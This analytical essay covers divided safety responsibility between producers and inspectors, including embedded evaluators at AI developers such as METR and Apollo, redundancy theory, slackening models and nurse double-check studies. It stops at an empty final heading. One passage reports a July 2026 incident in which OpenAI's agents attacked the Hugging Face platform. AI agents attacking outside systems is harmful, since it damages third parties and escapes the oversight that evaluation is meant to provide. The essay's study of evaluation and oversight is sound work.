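# Divided responsibility for safety: contractor staff, government inspectors and embedded evaluators at AI developers

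## Who does the work, who inspects it and who answers for it

Responsibility for safety is divided when one organisation does dangerous work and another, usually a government agency, checks that work on site. Weapons factories, nuclear power stations, aircraft makers and large banks all operate under some version of this arrangement. The producer is the organisation that does the work and manages it day to day, and may be a contractor, a manufacturer, a licensee, a bank or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI). A government inspector is a public employee who checks the producer's work and may accept it, reject it or report on it.

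Two groups responsible for safety often achieve more of it than one, since the second can catch what the first missed. But each may also rely on the other to catch problems, the two may disagree after an accident about whose failure it was, and the work may take longer for little gain. The extent to which each of these happens, and under what conditions, is an empirical question.

In September 2026, Amodei committed his company, the AI developer Anthropic, to letting outside evaluators work inside it (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He cited as a precedent the supervisors who work among the staff of some banks. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival developer OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

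### Four meanings of responsibility

In discussions of safety, people use "responsibility" to mean at least four things, and many disputes after accidents come from confusing them.

Doing the work means laying the weld, approving the loan or training the model. Whoever does the work also chooses the method, the pace and the staff, so their choices largely determine safety before any inspector arrives. Checking means comparing the work with a standard by measuring the product, reading the records or watching the job. Authority to stop is the power to halt the work or refuse the result. Answering means bearing the consequences when the work fails, which can include prosecution, a lost licence, a bill for damages or a ruined reputation.

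On an ordinary building site, doing the work, inspecting it, letting the next step begin and answering for defects are separate responsibilities. An electrician wires a new house, and a town inspector must check the wiring and sign it off before the plasterers can close the walls. This is a hold point, a step at which work must stop until a named inspector releases it. If a bad joint causes a fire five years later, the owner's claim will normally be against the electrician or the builder. In many places the owner will find it very hard to recover anything from the town, even though its inspector looked at the same joint and passed it.

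Those who check safety lack the authority to stop the work more often than an outsider might expect. One proposed American framework for the most capable AI models would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy institute, pointed out that CAISI could not block a release under this framework, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. An evaluator that cannot block a release has to persuade someone else to act, so what it may publish, and when, matters a great deal.

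Inspectors can also have more formal authority than they use. An inspector who may legally stop a production line will do so less often than the rules allow if it would mean facing a furious customer and an unsympathetic superior.

### Five ways of dividing it

In the simplest arrangement, the customer's own staff inspect and accept the work. When an army orders boots, its inspector goes to the factory, checks the stitching and soles of some pairs from each batch against the specification, and accepts or rejects the batch. The bootmaker does the work and normally checks it too. The inspector cannot run the factory but can refuse its output, which is a strong form of authority to stop because the bootmaker earns nothing from a rejected batch. Before acceptance, the bootmaker answers for bad boots. Afterwards, it can point to the inspector's signature, and the army may have to bear the cost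 of any defect its inspector should have seen.

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant, the state owns the site and a private company runs it under contract. At an ammunition plant, for example, the army owns the land, the buildings and most of the machines, while the company hires the workforce and runs the filling lines. The company's quality department does most of the routine checking, and government staff at the site watch the company. Either the company or the government staff can stop the line. Responsibility for an accident is less clear than in a private factory, because the state may have supplied the faulty machine or put off replacing it. The state may also promise to cover the contractor's losses from an accident, since few companies could insure an explosives or nuclear site on ordinary terms. The contractor then mainly risks losing its fee and its chance of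 the next contract.

A private company may instead own its plant and operate it under a government licence, with inspectors on the premises, as in nuclear power. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and posts resident inspectors, whose permanent place of work is the power station. These inspectors see only a sample of the work, and the licensee remains primarily responsible for checking its own work and shutting the reactor down when something is wrong. The agency can order a shutdown, but a resident inspector who finds a problem will usually report it to superiors rather than give the order personally. The licensee answers for failure more clearly than the contractor in a GOCO plant does, because the government neither owns the plant nor buys its product.

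Delegation means letting the producer's employees make inspection findings on the government's behalf. An engineer employed by an aircraft manufacturer might examine the test results for a seat fitting, decide that the fitting meets the safety rule, and sign to that effect for the aviation authority. Governments do this because the manufacturer has the specialists and the authority could never hire enough of them. The engineer answers to both the authority and the manufacturer, which pays the engineer's salary. The authority can still withhold the aircraft's certificate, but it bases that decision largely on findings it did not make. If the fitting fails, the manufacturer faces the claims, and the authority has to explain why it trusted the manufacturer's employees.

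A third-party evaluator is an outside body, neither the producer nor the government, that tests or audits the producer's work. In a financial audit, for example, a company pays an accounting firm to examine its books. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) proposed this as a model for AI, arguing that independent verification could become a trusted sign that someone other than the seller had evaluated a system. An auditor can restrain a company only by withholding or qualifying its opinion. The company also chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. Experts have raised the same concern about AI because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported.

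That concern extends to access as well as payment. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and now has staff working inside Anthropic, accepts no compensation for this work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Such an evaluator has no fee to lose, but it cannot do its job if the developer withdraws access. By contrast, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, says that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the figure is right, an unwelcome finding could put at risk an account that is large even for a firm of Accenture's size. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation.

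The table sets out the usual position in each arrangement. Particular contracts and statutes depart from it.

| Arrangement | Does the work | Checks it | Can stop it | Answers when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inspects and accepts | Contractor | Contractor, then the customer's inspectors | Customer, by refusing the goods | Contractor until acceptance; afterwards the customer may bear defects it should have seen |
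| GOCO plant | Contractor | Contractor's quality staff, with government staff watching | Contractor or government | Often the state in money; the contractor through its fee and future contracts |
| Licensed operator with resident inspectors | Licensee | Licensee, with resident inspectors sampling | Licensee first; the agency by order | Licensee |
| Delegation | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's employees, on the government's behalf | Government, by withholding approval | Manufacturer in law and money; the government mostly in reputation |
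| Producer hires a third-party evaluator | Producer | Producer, then the evaluator | Producer; the evaluator can only withhold its opinion | Producer; the evaluator for its own negligence and in reputation |

The embedded evaluators now entering AI companies belong in the last row. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside an AI developer over a period, with access to internal systems. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces a pilot in which six people from Apollo, an evaluation firm, are to spend four months inside OpenAI. Like resident inspectors, they will be close to the work, but they will not have the state's authority. That may change, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation.

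Employee-like access, a term that comes up constantly in negotiations over such schemes, means access to tools, records and colleagues comparable to that of the developer's own staff doing similar work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's version of the standard, which is access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". People can disagree about what this requires, because a company's employees do not all have the same access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has said no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

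A redaction right is the producer's right to have passages removed from an evaluator's report before publication. How much weaker it is than a veto depends on how narrowly the parties define it. Anthropic can require METR to remove material only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

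### What would count as success

Three outcomes matter in judging any of these arrangements. The most obvious is the share of faults that somebody finds before they do harm. This share is hard to measure in the field because the total number of faults is usually unknown. If a factory's inspectors reported 200 defects last year and 300 this year, the inspectors may have improved or the welders may have got worse, and we can't tell which from the count alone. An experimenter can plant a known number of faults and count how many the checkers find, but this is seldom possible in a working plant, so field evidence on this outcome needs more caution than experimental evidence.

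It should also be clear who answers for a failure. A fair test is whether the producer and the inspector, asked before anything has gone wrong, would name the same party as the one who must pay for a failure and account for it in public. Clarity is useful partly because a producer that knows it will bear the loss has a reason to take care. But clarity does not guarantee care. If a state agrees to cover every loss at a plant it owns, everyone knows who will pay, but the company running the plant has less reason to spend its own money on prevention.

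The remaining outcome is the burden of duplication and friction. Duplication adds wages, and the producer's staff spend hours repeating demonstrations for a second audience. Friction includes delay at hold points and effort spent on disputes over access, records and what counts as a fault. AI evaluation already has a dispute of this sort. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, that the details a developer regards as trade secrets can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. Some friction comes with any checking, and an inspector who never delays anything is probably not finding much.

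### Duplication and independent checking

Whether a second check is worth doing depends heavily on how it differs from the first. A second check is independent, rather than a duplicate, if it tests something different or if the checker views the same evidence differently because of their training, employer or interests.

A shared blind spot is a fault that two checkers miss for the same reason, so the second check adds nothing. Suppose a batch contains 100 faulty welds and the producer's inspector finds 80 of them. A government inspector, who also catches 80 per cent of faults, then examines the batch. If her misses are unrelated to his, she finds 16 of the remaining 20, and four faulty welds leave the factory. But if both inspectors rely on the same surface gauge, and the 20 missed welds all have cracks beneath the surface, she finds none of them, and the customer who paid for two inspections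 receives 20 faulty welds. Using the gauge more carefully would not have helped, but an X-ray machine might have. Most real cases fall somewhere between these two.

Much of the case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that they can check things outside testers don't see. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such testing could not have caught a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is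 becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the reasoning is still sound, since testing a finished model can't reveal harm done while the company was developing it.

Slackening and capture can also spoil a well-designed second check. Slackening means that a checker makes less effort because someone else is also checking. In the weld example, the producer's inspector might find 65 faults where he used to find 80, because he assumes the government's inspector will pick up the rest. Capture is an inspector's drift towards the interests or outlook of the producer he inspects. Economists have used the term on a larger scale. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* noted that sceptics now raise the charge of capture against AI companies that ask for rules.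 An individual inspector's drift can be much more modest and need not involve a bribe or the promise of a job. After three years of sharing a canteen with the plant's engineers, an inspector may come to see a recurring leak as they do, as a nuisance that everyone understands, and stop writing it down.

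## What theory predicts when two parties check the same work

The political scientist Martin Landau thought public agencies could become reliable through redundancy, which means having more than one way of doing the same job. Reformers of public administration have often treated such duplication as waste. Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot later explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that redundancy is what makes an airliner reliable.

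He also thought that duplication was the only way to discover mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints a passage in which he wrote that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". For example, if one inspector finds 45 faults in a batch, nobody knows how many he missed. Suppose a second inspector, working separately, finds 40 faults, including 36 of the first inspector's 45. That is 80 per cent of the faults he found, so if she did equally well on the rest, her 40 are about 80 per cent of the total and the batch held about 50. Between them they have found 49. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

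Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) uses arithmetic to make the case for redundancy in government. In an example quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, a car has two brake circuits, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the circuits are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely, both fail one time in 100. With a third circuit, all three fail one time in 1,000. The same multiplication applies to inspectors. If two inspectors each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, both miss only 1 per cent, so adding the second cuts missed faults tenfold without either inspector getting better at the job.

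### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the checkers are independent, and redundant parts often aren't. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, recounts the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down when the software produced a number too large for the system to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which therefore reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later.

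Suppose that each inspector still misses 10 per cent of faults, but that 5 per cent of all faults are invisible to both. Each then misses about 5.3 per cent of the visible faults (5 out of every 95). Together they miss all of the invisible faults and about 0.3 per cent of the visible ones, so the pair's miss rate is about 5.3 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that independent misses would give. A third inspector of the same kind would reduce it only to about 5 per cent. Neither inspector's own record would reveal the problem, since each still catches 90 per cent of faults. Estimating the total number of faults by comparing their lists would not reveal it either, because the invisible faults appear on neither list and the estimate would be too low.

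Hiring the second checker from a different organisation may not help much. Downer points out that designers from similar professional cultures, given the same problem statement, tend to produce similar designs. Inspectors who trained on the same course and work from the same manual will probably overlook similar things.

Checkers can also introduce the same fault into everything they check. Downer reports that the same maintenance staff checked all three engines on a Lockheed L-1011 airliner and refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that stop them leaking in flight, and several engines then failed. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must now have different people work on each engine when both need the same maintenance job.

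Scott Sagan made this kind of failure, which he called common-mode error, central to his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a warning against simply adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. A common-mode error is a fault that makes all the components fail together, and Sagan argued that an extra component can make it more likely. Downer gives an example with invented figures, in which each engine on an aircraft has one chance in ten of failing during a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, which can otherwise fly on a single engine. Disaster then occurs on about 2.8 per cent of flights with two engines and about 3.9 per cent with four, because the extra engines increase the risk of explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. A second inspection can add risk in a similar way whenever the inspector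 has to open, dismantle or restart something that was working.

### Slackening

Inspectors who know that someone else is checking the same work may put in less effort. Sagan called this "social shirking", and he noted that engineers rarely consider it because their redundant units, such as brake circuits, are usually inanimate.

Two inspectors who would each miss 10 per cent of faults when working alone might relax when paired, until each misses 30 per cent. Together they would then miss 9 per cent, which is hardly better than one careful inspector and costs twice the wages. If each misses more than about 32 per cent (the square root of 10 per cent), the pair misses more faults than one careful inspector would.

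A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows when checkers might relax that far. Let p be the probability that a checker catches a fault. Reaching p costs the checker cp²/2 in effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A fault that gets through costs the checker L, perhaps in blame or lost pay. A lone checker chooses p to minimise the sum of the two:

cp²/2 + (1 − p)L

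Per unit of p, a small increase requires cp in effort and saves L. The checker stops increasing p when these are equal, at p = L/c.

Now add a second checker, who also suffers L from a missed fault and who catches faults with probability q. A fault gets through only if both miss it, so the first checker minimises:

cp²/2 + (1 − p)(1 − q)L

Extra effort now saves only (1 − q)L, because the colleague would have caught the other faults anyway. The best choice is therefore p = (1 − q)L/c. Because the two checkers are alike, p = q, which gives p = L/(L + c).

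| L/c | One checker alone catches | Each of two catches | Two together catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 38% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 44% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 47% | 72% |

Two checkers catch more errors than one when L/c is below about 0.62, and fewer when it is above. Slackening therefore does the most harm where a lone checker would have been careful, because a careful colleague leaves little for the other to find. At L/c = 0.8, the two also put in less effort in total than a lone checker, about 0.20c against 0.32c. The arrangement suits them both, which is one reason to doubt that they would report the problem.

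The result depends on how the cost of effort rises. The formula above lets a checker reach perfection at a finite cost of c/2, which no real inspector can do. If each halving of the miss rate costs the same amount instead, slackening exactly cancels the gain from a second checker, and the pair catches just what one checker would have caught alone. If the cost rises more steeply than that as misses approach zero, for example in proportion to p/(1 − p), two checkers always catch more than one. The model therefore shows that slackening could cancel the gain from a second checker, but not whether it does in any particular plant.

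The model also leaves out that real inspectors differ in skill, may take pride in finding what a colleague missed, and often work in sequence, with the second knowing what the first has passed. It includes no false alarms or shared blind spots. It also treats the number of faults as fixed, although the welder may take less care knowing that two people will check the weld.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's own illustration, which assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. A force of six guards is then useless. Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that a small change in the assumption gives a different result. If each added guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force does far better at its peak and never collapses.

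Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions give similar results for a second checker, though not for a sixth guard. If each guard gets a separate chance to stop an intruder, two guards are 84 per cent effective on Sagan's figures and 87 per cent on Bunn's, compared with 75 per cent for one guard. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. That objection may hold for guards, who would fight together, but it applies less to inspectors, because each gets a separate chance to find the same fault.

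Bunn also argued that people can be more effective in larger numbers. Guards who believe that attackers would badly outgun them say they would probably run, whereas a larger force might stand and fight. An inspector might similarly be more willing to confront a plant manager if she had a colleague's findings to support her. But Bunn warned that hurried expansion can also do harm, because managers may lower their hiring standards, hold down pay or make the existing guards work longer hours. He acknowledged that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were.

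Sagan's other concern was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. He cited research finding that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. He interpreted the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in the same way. Similarly, a factory producer might speed up the line or cut its own quality staff because it expects government inspectors to catch the defects it misses.

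Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found support for two of them. Common-mode errors made adding guards backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Such a simulation can only show that the mechanisms are coherent and how they interact; it does not measure how much people actually shirk.

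### Incentives and conflicting aims

Economists have a more general account of why effort slackens. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows how free riding arises when people combine their efforts into one result and divide it among themselves. Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give the two conditions behind the problem: pay can depend only on the team's total output, because nobody can observe individual effort, and the shares must add up to exactly that total.

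Suppose an extra hour of checking costs an inspector the equivalent of $60 and saves a two-person team $100. If the two split the savings equally, the inspector gains only $50 and won't work the extra hour, even though it would leave the team $40 better off. For both inspectors to put in the right effort, each must gain the full $100 from an extra hour, but the team can't pay the same $100 to both. An outsider has to put in the missing money or take money when the team falls short. For example, an employer could pay both a bonus if the team meets its target and keep the money if it doesn't. A government does something similar when it fines a producer for the full loss from a defect and disciplines its own inspector just as heavily, since the penalties together exceed the loss.

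*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that this remedy does not generally work when team members dislike risk. The paper also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one person after a bad result. This contract can produce the right effort in a wider range of conditions than any other that keeps all the money within the team, but an inspectorate seems unlikely to adopt it.

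Holmstrom found that competition between agents is valuable only for the information it reveals. Someone who manages inspectors can get this information by comparing their results. If two inspectors each find three faults in the same batch, the batch was probably fairly clean. But if one finds three and the other finds thirty, the first probably missed many faults, which neither total would have shown alone.

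So far the checkers have wanted the same thing as their employer and differed only in how hard they would work for it. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to a task when the agencies have aims of their own. Duplication can help her when none shares her aims. It helps less when even one comes close to sharing them, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the work to the others. Duplication can also be unnecessary if she can take the job away from an agency that disappoints her.

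Applied to safety, Ting's results suggest that a government gains most from a second checker when it does not fully trust either checker and cannot easily replace either. For example, a shipyard's quality department under pressure to deliver on time and a naval inspector with his own reasons to keep the programme on schedule might both fall short of what the government wants, but in different ways. Adding people alongside an inspector everyone trusts may achieve little, because they will leave the work to her.

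### Whose approval is needed

A second checker also affects how often safe work is rejected. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) centres on the trade-off between two errors, accepting something unsafe and rejecting something safe. A second checker's effect on each error depends on whether both checkers must approve or either one's approval is enough.

Suppose each checker accepts 10 per cent of faulty items and rejects 5 per cent of good ones, and that they err independently.

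| Rule | Faulty items accepted | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two checkers, one approval is enough | 19% | 0.25% |

The 1 per cent figure from Bendor-style arithmetic therefore holds only if either checker alone can block the item. If one approval is enough, two checkers let through nearly twice as many faulty items as one, because a producer turned down by the first can try the second.

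If both checkers must approve every item in a batch of 1,000, of which 20 are faulty, the second checker's veto keeps out about two more faulty items and rejects about 47 more good ones. That trade-off is well worth making for parachutes but not for garden chairs. Producers are also likely to press for the requirement to be relaxed, because they can see all the good items that the inspectors rejected, while nobody sees the accidents that the inspectors prevented.

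Evaluators who cannot block a release, such as those now entering AI companies, fall outside both rules, because the producer's own approval is enough.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that when something goes wrong it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible. He called this the "problem of many hands." He thought that people should still judge each official by what that official contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion was a genuine excuse.

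This problem arises on a small scale when two inspectors sign the same record. The producer's inspector can truthfully say that the government approved the weld, and the government's inspector can say that she relied on the producer's records. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts an older argument for avoiding such situations, from a dispute in the early 1940s between the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer. Finer held that clear lines of command and control are the basis of ministerial responsibility in a democracy.

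Confusion about blame also reduces the effort checkers make beforehand. The effort model assumed that each of the two checkers suffers the full loss L from a missed fault. If they expect to share the blame equally, each faces only L/2. At L/c = 0.8, the pair then catches about 49 per cent of faults, compared with 80 per cent for a lone checker facing the whole loss. Under this assumption, two checkers do worse than one at every value of L/c. So it matters a great deal whether a government that sends in an inspector leaves the producer's liability intact or takes on some of it.

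### Restoring the gain

A second checker can still be useful. Most of the losses arise when two people do the same task in the same way for a shared result, and whoever designs an inspection scheme can change each of those conditions.

One remedy is to make each checker's findings traceable. Suppose the two record their findings separately, and each suffers L for any fault he or she missed, even if the other caught it. Neither then gains by relying on the other, so each goes back to catching a fault with probability p = L/c. At L/c = 0.8, the pair catches 96 per cent of faults instead of 69 per cent. This is hard to do in practice because someone must compare the two sets of findings, and faults that both checkers missed come to light only later or in a test with planted faults.

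Separate tasks make it easier to see who is responsible. In Rauh's (2018) example of a pin factory with a clear division of labour, the employer presumably knows which worker to blame if the pins lack sharp points. It is harder to assign blame in a restaurant, where an unhappy customer may have disliked either the food or the service. If one inspector checks only the welds and another only the wiring, neither can rely on the other to catch what they miss. But nobody takes a second look at anything, so the catch rate returns to 80 per cent and goes no higher. Separate tasks therefore suit a plant where the main worry is that inspectors will slacken, but are a poor choice where even careful inspectors miss a lot.

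Two inspectors are less likely to share blind spots if they use different methods. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of faults were invisible to both inspectors. If the second inspector uses a method that can detect those faults but is blind to a different 5 per cent, the pair's miss rate falls from 5.3 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, even though each inspector still misses 10 per cent. Downer describes navy navigators who compare a satellite fix with bearings on landmarks for much the same reason. He cautions that in experiments on engineered systems, diverse designs did better than identical copies but worse than they would have if their failures were fully independent. Storms, moisture or a mistaken idea of normal conditions can cause two quite different instruments to fail at once.

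### What to look for

Laboratory experiments with planted faults can test several of these claims directly. People who know that someone else will check the same items should catch fewer faults than people who believe they are working alone, and the gap should shrink or disappear when they expect to be held individually accountable for faults they miss. If the effort model is roughly right, the gap should also be widest among people who are most careful when working alone.

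The same experiments can measure shared blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10 of 100 planted faults and their misses are independent, they will miss about one fault in common. If they miss five in common, they share a weakness, and a checker with different training or a different instrument should reduce the overlap more than another checker of the same kind.

Theory predicts that plants where both parties must approve each item will release fewer faulty items but reject more good ones and have more delays. If overcompensation is strong, producers should cut their own checking or take more risks after government inspectors arrive. Theory also predicts more disputes about blame where two parties signed for the same item than where each signed for a separate task.

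Duplicate checks should also cost the producer more than the extra inspector's wages. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in data on public-private partnerships in China that contractors' compliance costs rose, though not linearly, with the redundancy of the bureaucracy overseeing them.

Bunn suggested using mock attacks at American nuclear sites to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. The sites already stage these attacks, with guards and attackers using a sophisticated form of laser tag, and the results would provide evidence that falls between laboratory experiments and accident records. He wanted people independent of the guards to design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. He also recognised that people may shirk less than usual when they know they are being tested.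 Similarly, an experimenter who plants faults for inspectors to find will tend to underestimate slackening if the inspectors know about the test.

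## Experiments and field data on second checkers

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people make less effort on a task they share with others. People clap more quietly when others are clapping, and pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. Few researchers have looked for social loafing in safety checks, but their results suggest that it depends heavily on how much of the first checker's work the second can see.

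### Checking in the laboratory

People slacken most clearly when two of them watch the same machine at the same time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two such experiments, one by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and one by Cymek in 2018. Participants supervised an automated system in a chemical plant and could cross-check its decisions. Those in pairs cross-checked less than those working alone. In one of the experiments, they checked so much less that a pair together covered no significantly larger share of the decisions than one person did. In two other experiments, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than single people did.

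Inspectors more often work one after the other. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot moved but did not inspect anything, and the researchers supplied the marks. Every defect in the first 240 images was marked, but five of the 24 in the last 80 were not. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

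The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager could not detect this drop in attention from inspectors' timesheets or by asking them.

The sample was small, and the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same result would give about 0.07, which is weaker evidence. Differences in practice and expectation could also explain the gap. People working alone had spent the whole session finding unmarked defects, while people working after the robot had met none in the first 240 images, so they had less practice and little reason to expect any. Searchers tend to miss things that rarely appear, whether or not anyone shares the task. A real inspector who follows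 a very good colleague also gets little practice at finding missed defects and has little reason to expect them.

Even so, the robot and a person together did better than a person alone. In the last 80 images, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and the person found about three more, so together they found about 22, assuming the person left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80 per cent of defects, or roughly 19 of 24. The lapse in attention led the team to miss about one defect it would otherwise have found.

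Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether seeing the first inspector's findings affects how the second inspector performs. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for 36 Es hidden in visual noise, along with some Fs that did not count as targets. A coloured frame warned people who took too long. In the first experiment, with 60 people, those working in pairs knew that their partner was inspecting the same images but did not see the partner's results. In the second, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stop, leaving nine Es for the second inspector to find unaided.

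| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings hidden: targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Findings passed on: targets found, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Findings passed on: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Findings passed on: false alarms per session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Inspectors did not slacken when the second inspector could not see the first's findings. When the findings were passed on, second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors, though not significantly less than people working alone. First inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their marks, took the longest. This would be expected if being answerable makes people careful, but the difference between first inspectors and people working alone fell just short of statistical significance.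 In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than single inspectors. They also raised more false alarms, because a mark by either person counted.

Cymek created these pairs by adding together the results of people whose computers were never connected, so the figures leave out how colleagues might help or hinder each other by talking.

Second inspectors slackened more in an earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Those who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less and missed more defects, while those who could not see the ratings did not slacken. Cymek suggests that the extra workload may explain why the effect was larger than in the mammogram task.

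People also rely on a colleague's check only if the colleague seems reliable. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. The closest of these studies to the weld inspections discussed earlier used ultrasonic images of a copper component. The researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced, but this made no difference to how many flaws they found, probably because they could see that the colleague had caught only 66 per cent.

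### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to verify the patient and the medicine before giving a high-risk drug. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say "that's five milligrams, isn't it?", and the second only has to agree. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, warns that nurses do both kinds of check under the same name. Two signatures on a chart therefore don't show that the second nurse checked the dose independently.

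A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. This 29 per cent reduction amounts to one error avoided for roughly every 1,160 medicines, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, double-checking was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk of a missed dose.

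A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking by nurses led to fewer errors in giving medicines than single-checking. It also found that most comparisons had not established whether nurses were checking independently. If most of the checks were primed, little can be learned from these comparisons about what an independent check would achieve. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, overstates the 2020 finding by citing it as showing that double-checking does not reduce errors.

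Simulations show that a double check can take place and still fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and did not notice the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48 per cent of the time.

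The 2026 review lists five reasons nurses cut corners on double checks: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. Only the last looks much like slackening. A hospital that wants better double checks may need to free a second nurse from other work before addressing motivation.

Comparisons between hospitals are hard to interpret because hospitals choose their own rules. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks did not differ clearly from units that checked every drug. If double-checking explained the difference, the units without it should have reported frequent errors most often.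 The units that checked only high-alert drugs may have introduced those checks because of past errors, or they may have been more willing to report errors.

### Who pays the inspector: the Gujarat trial

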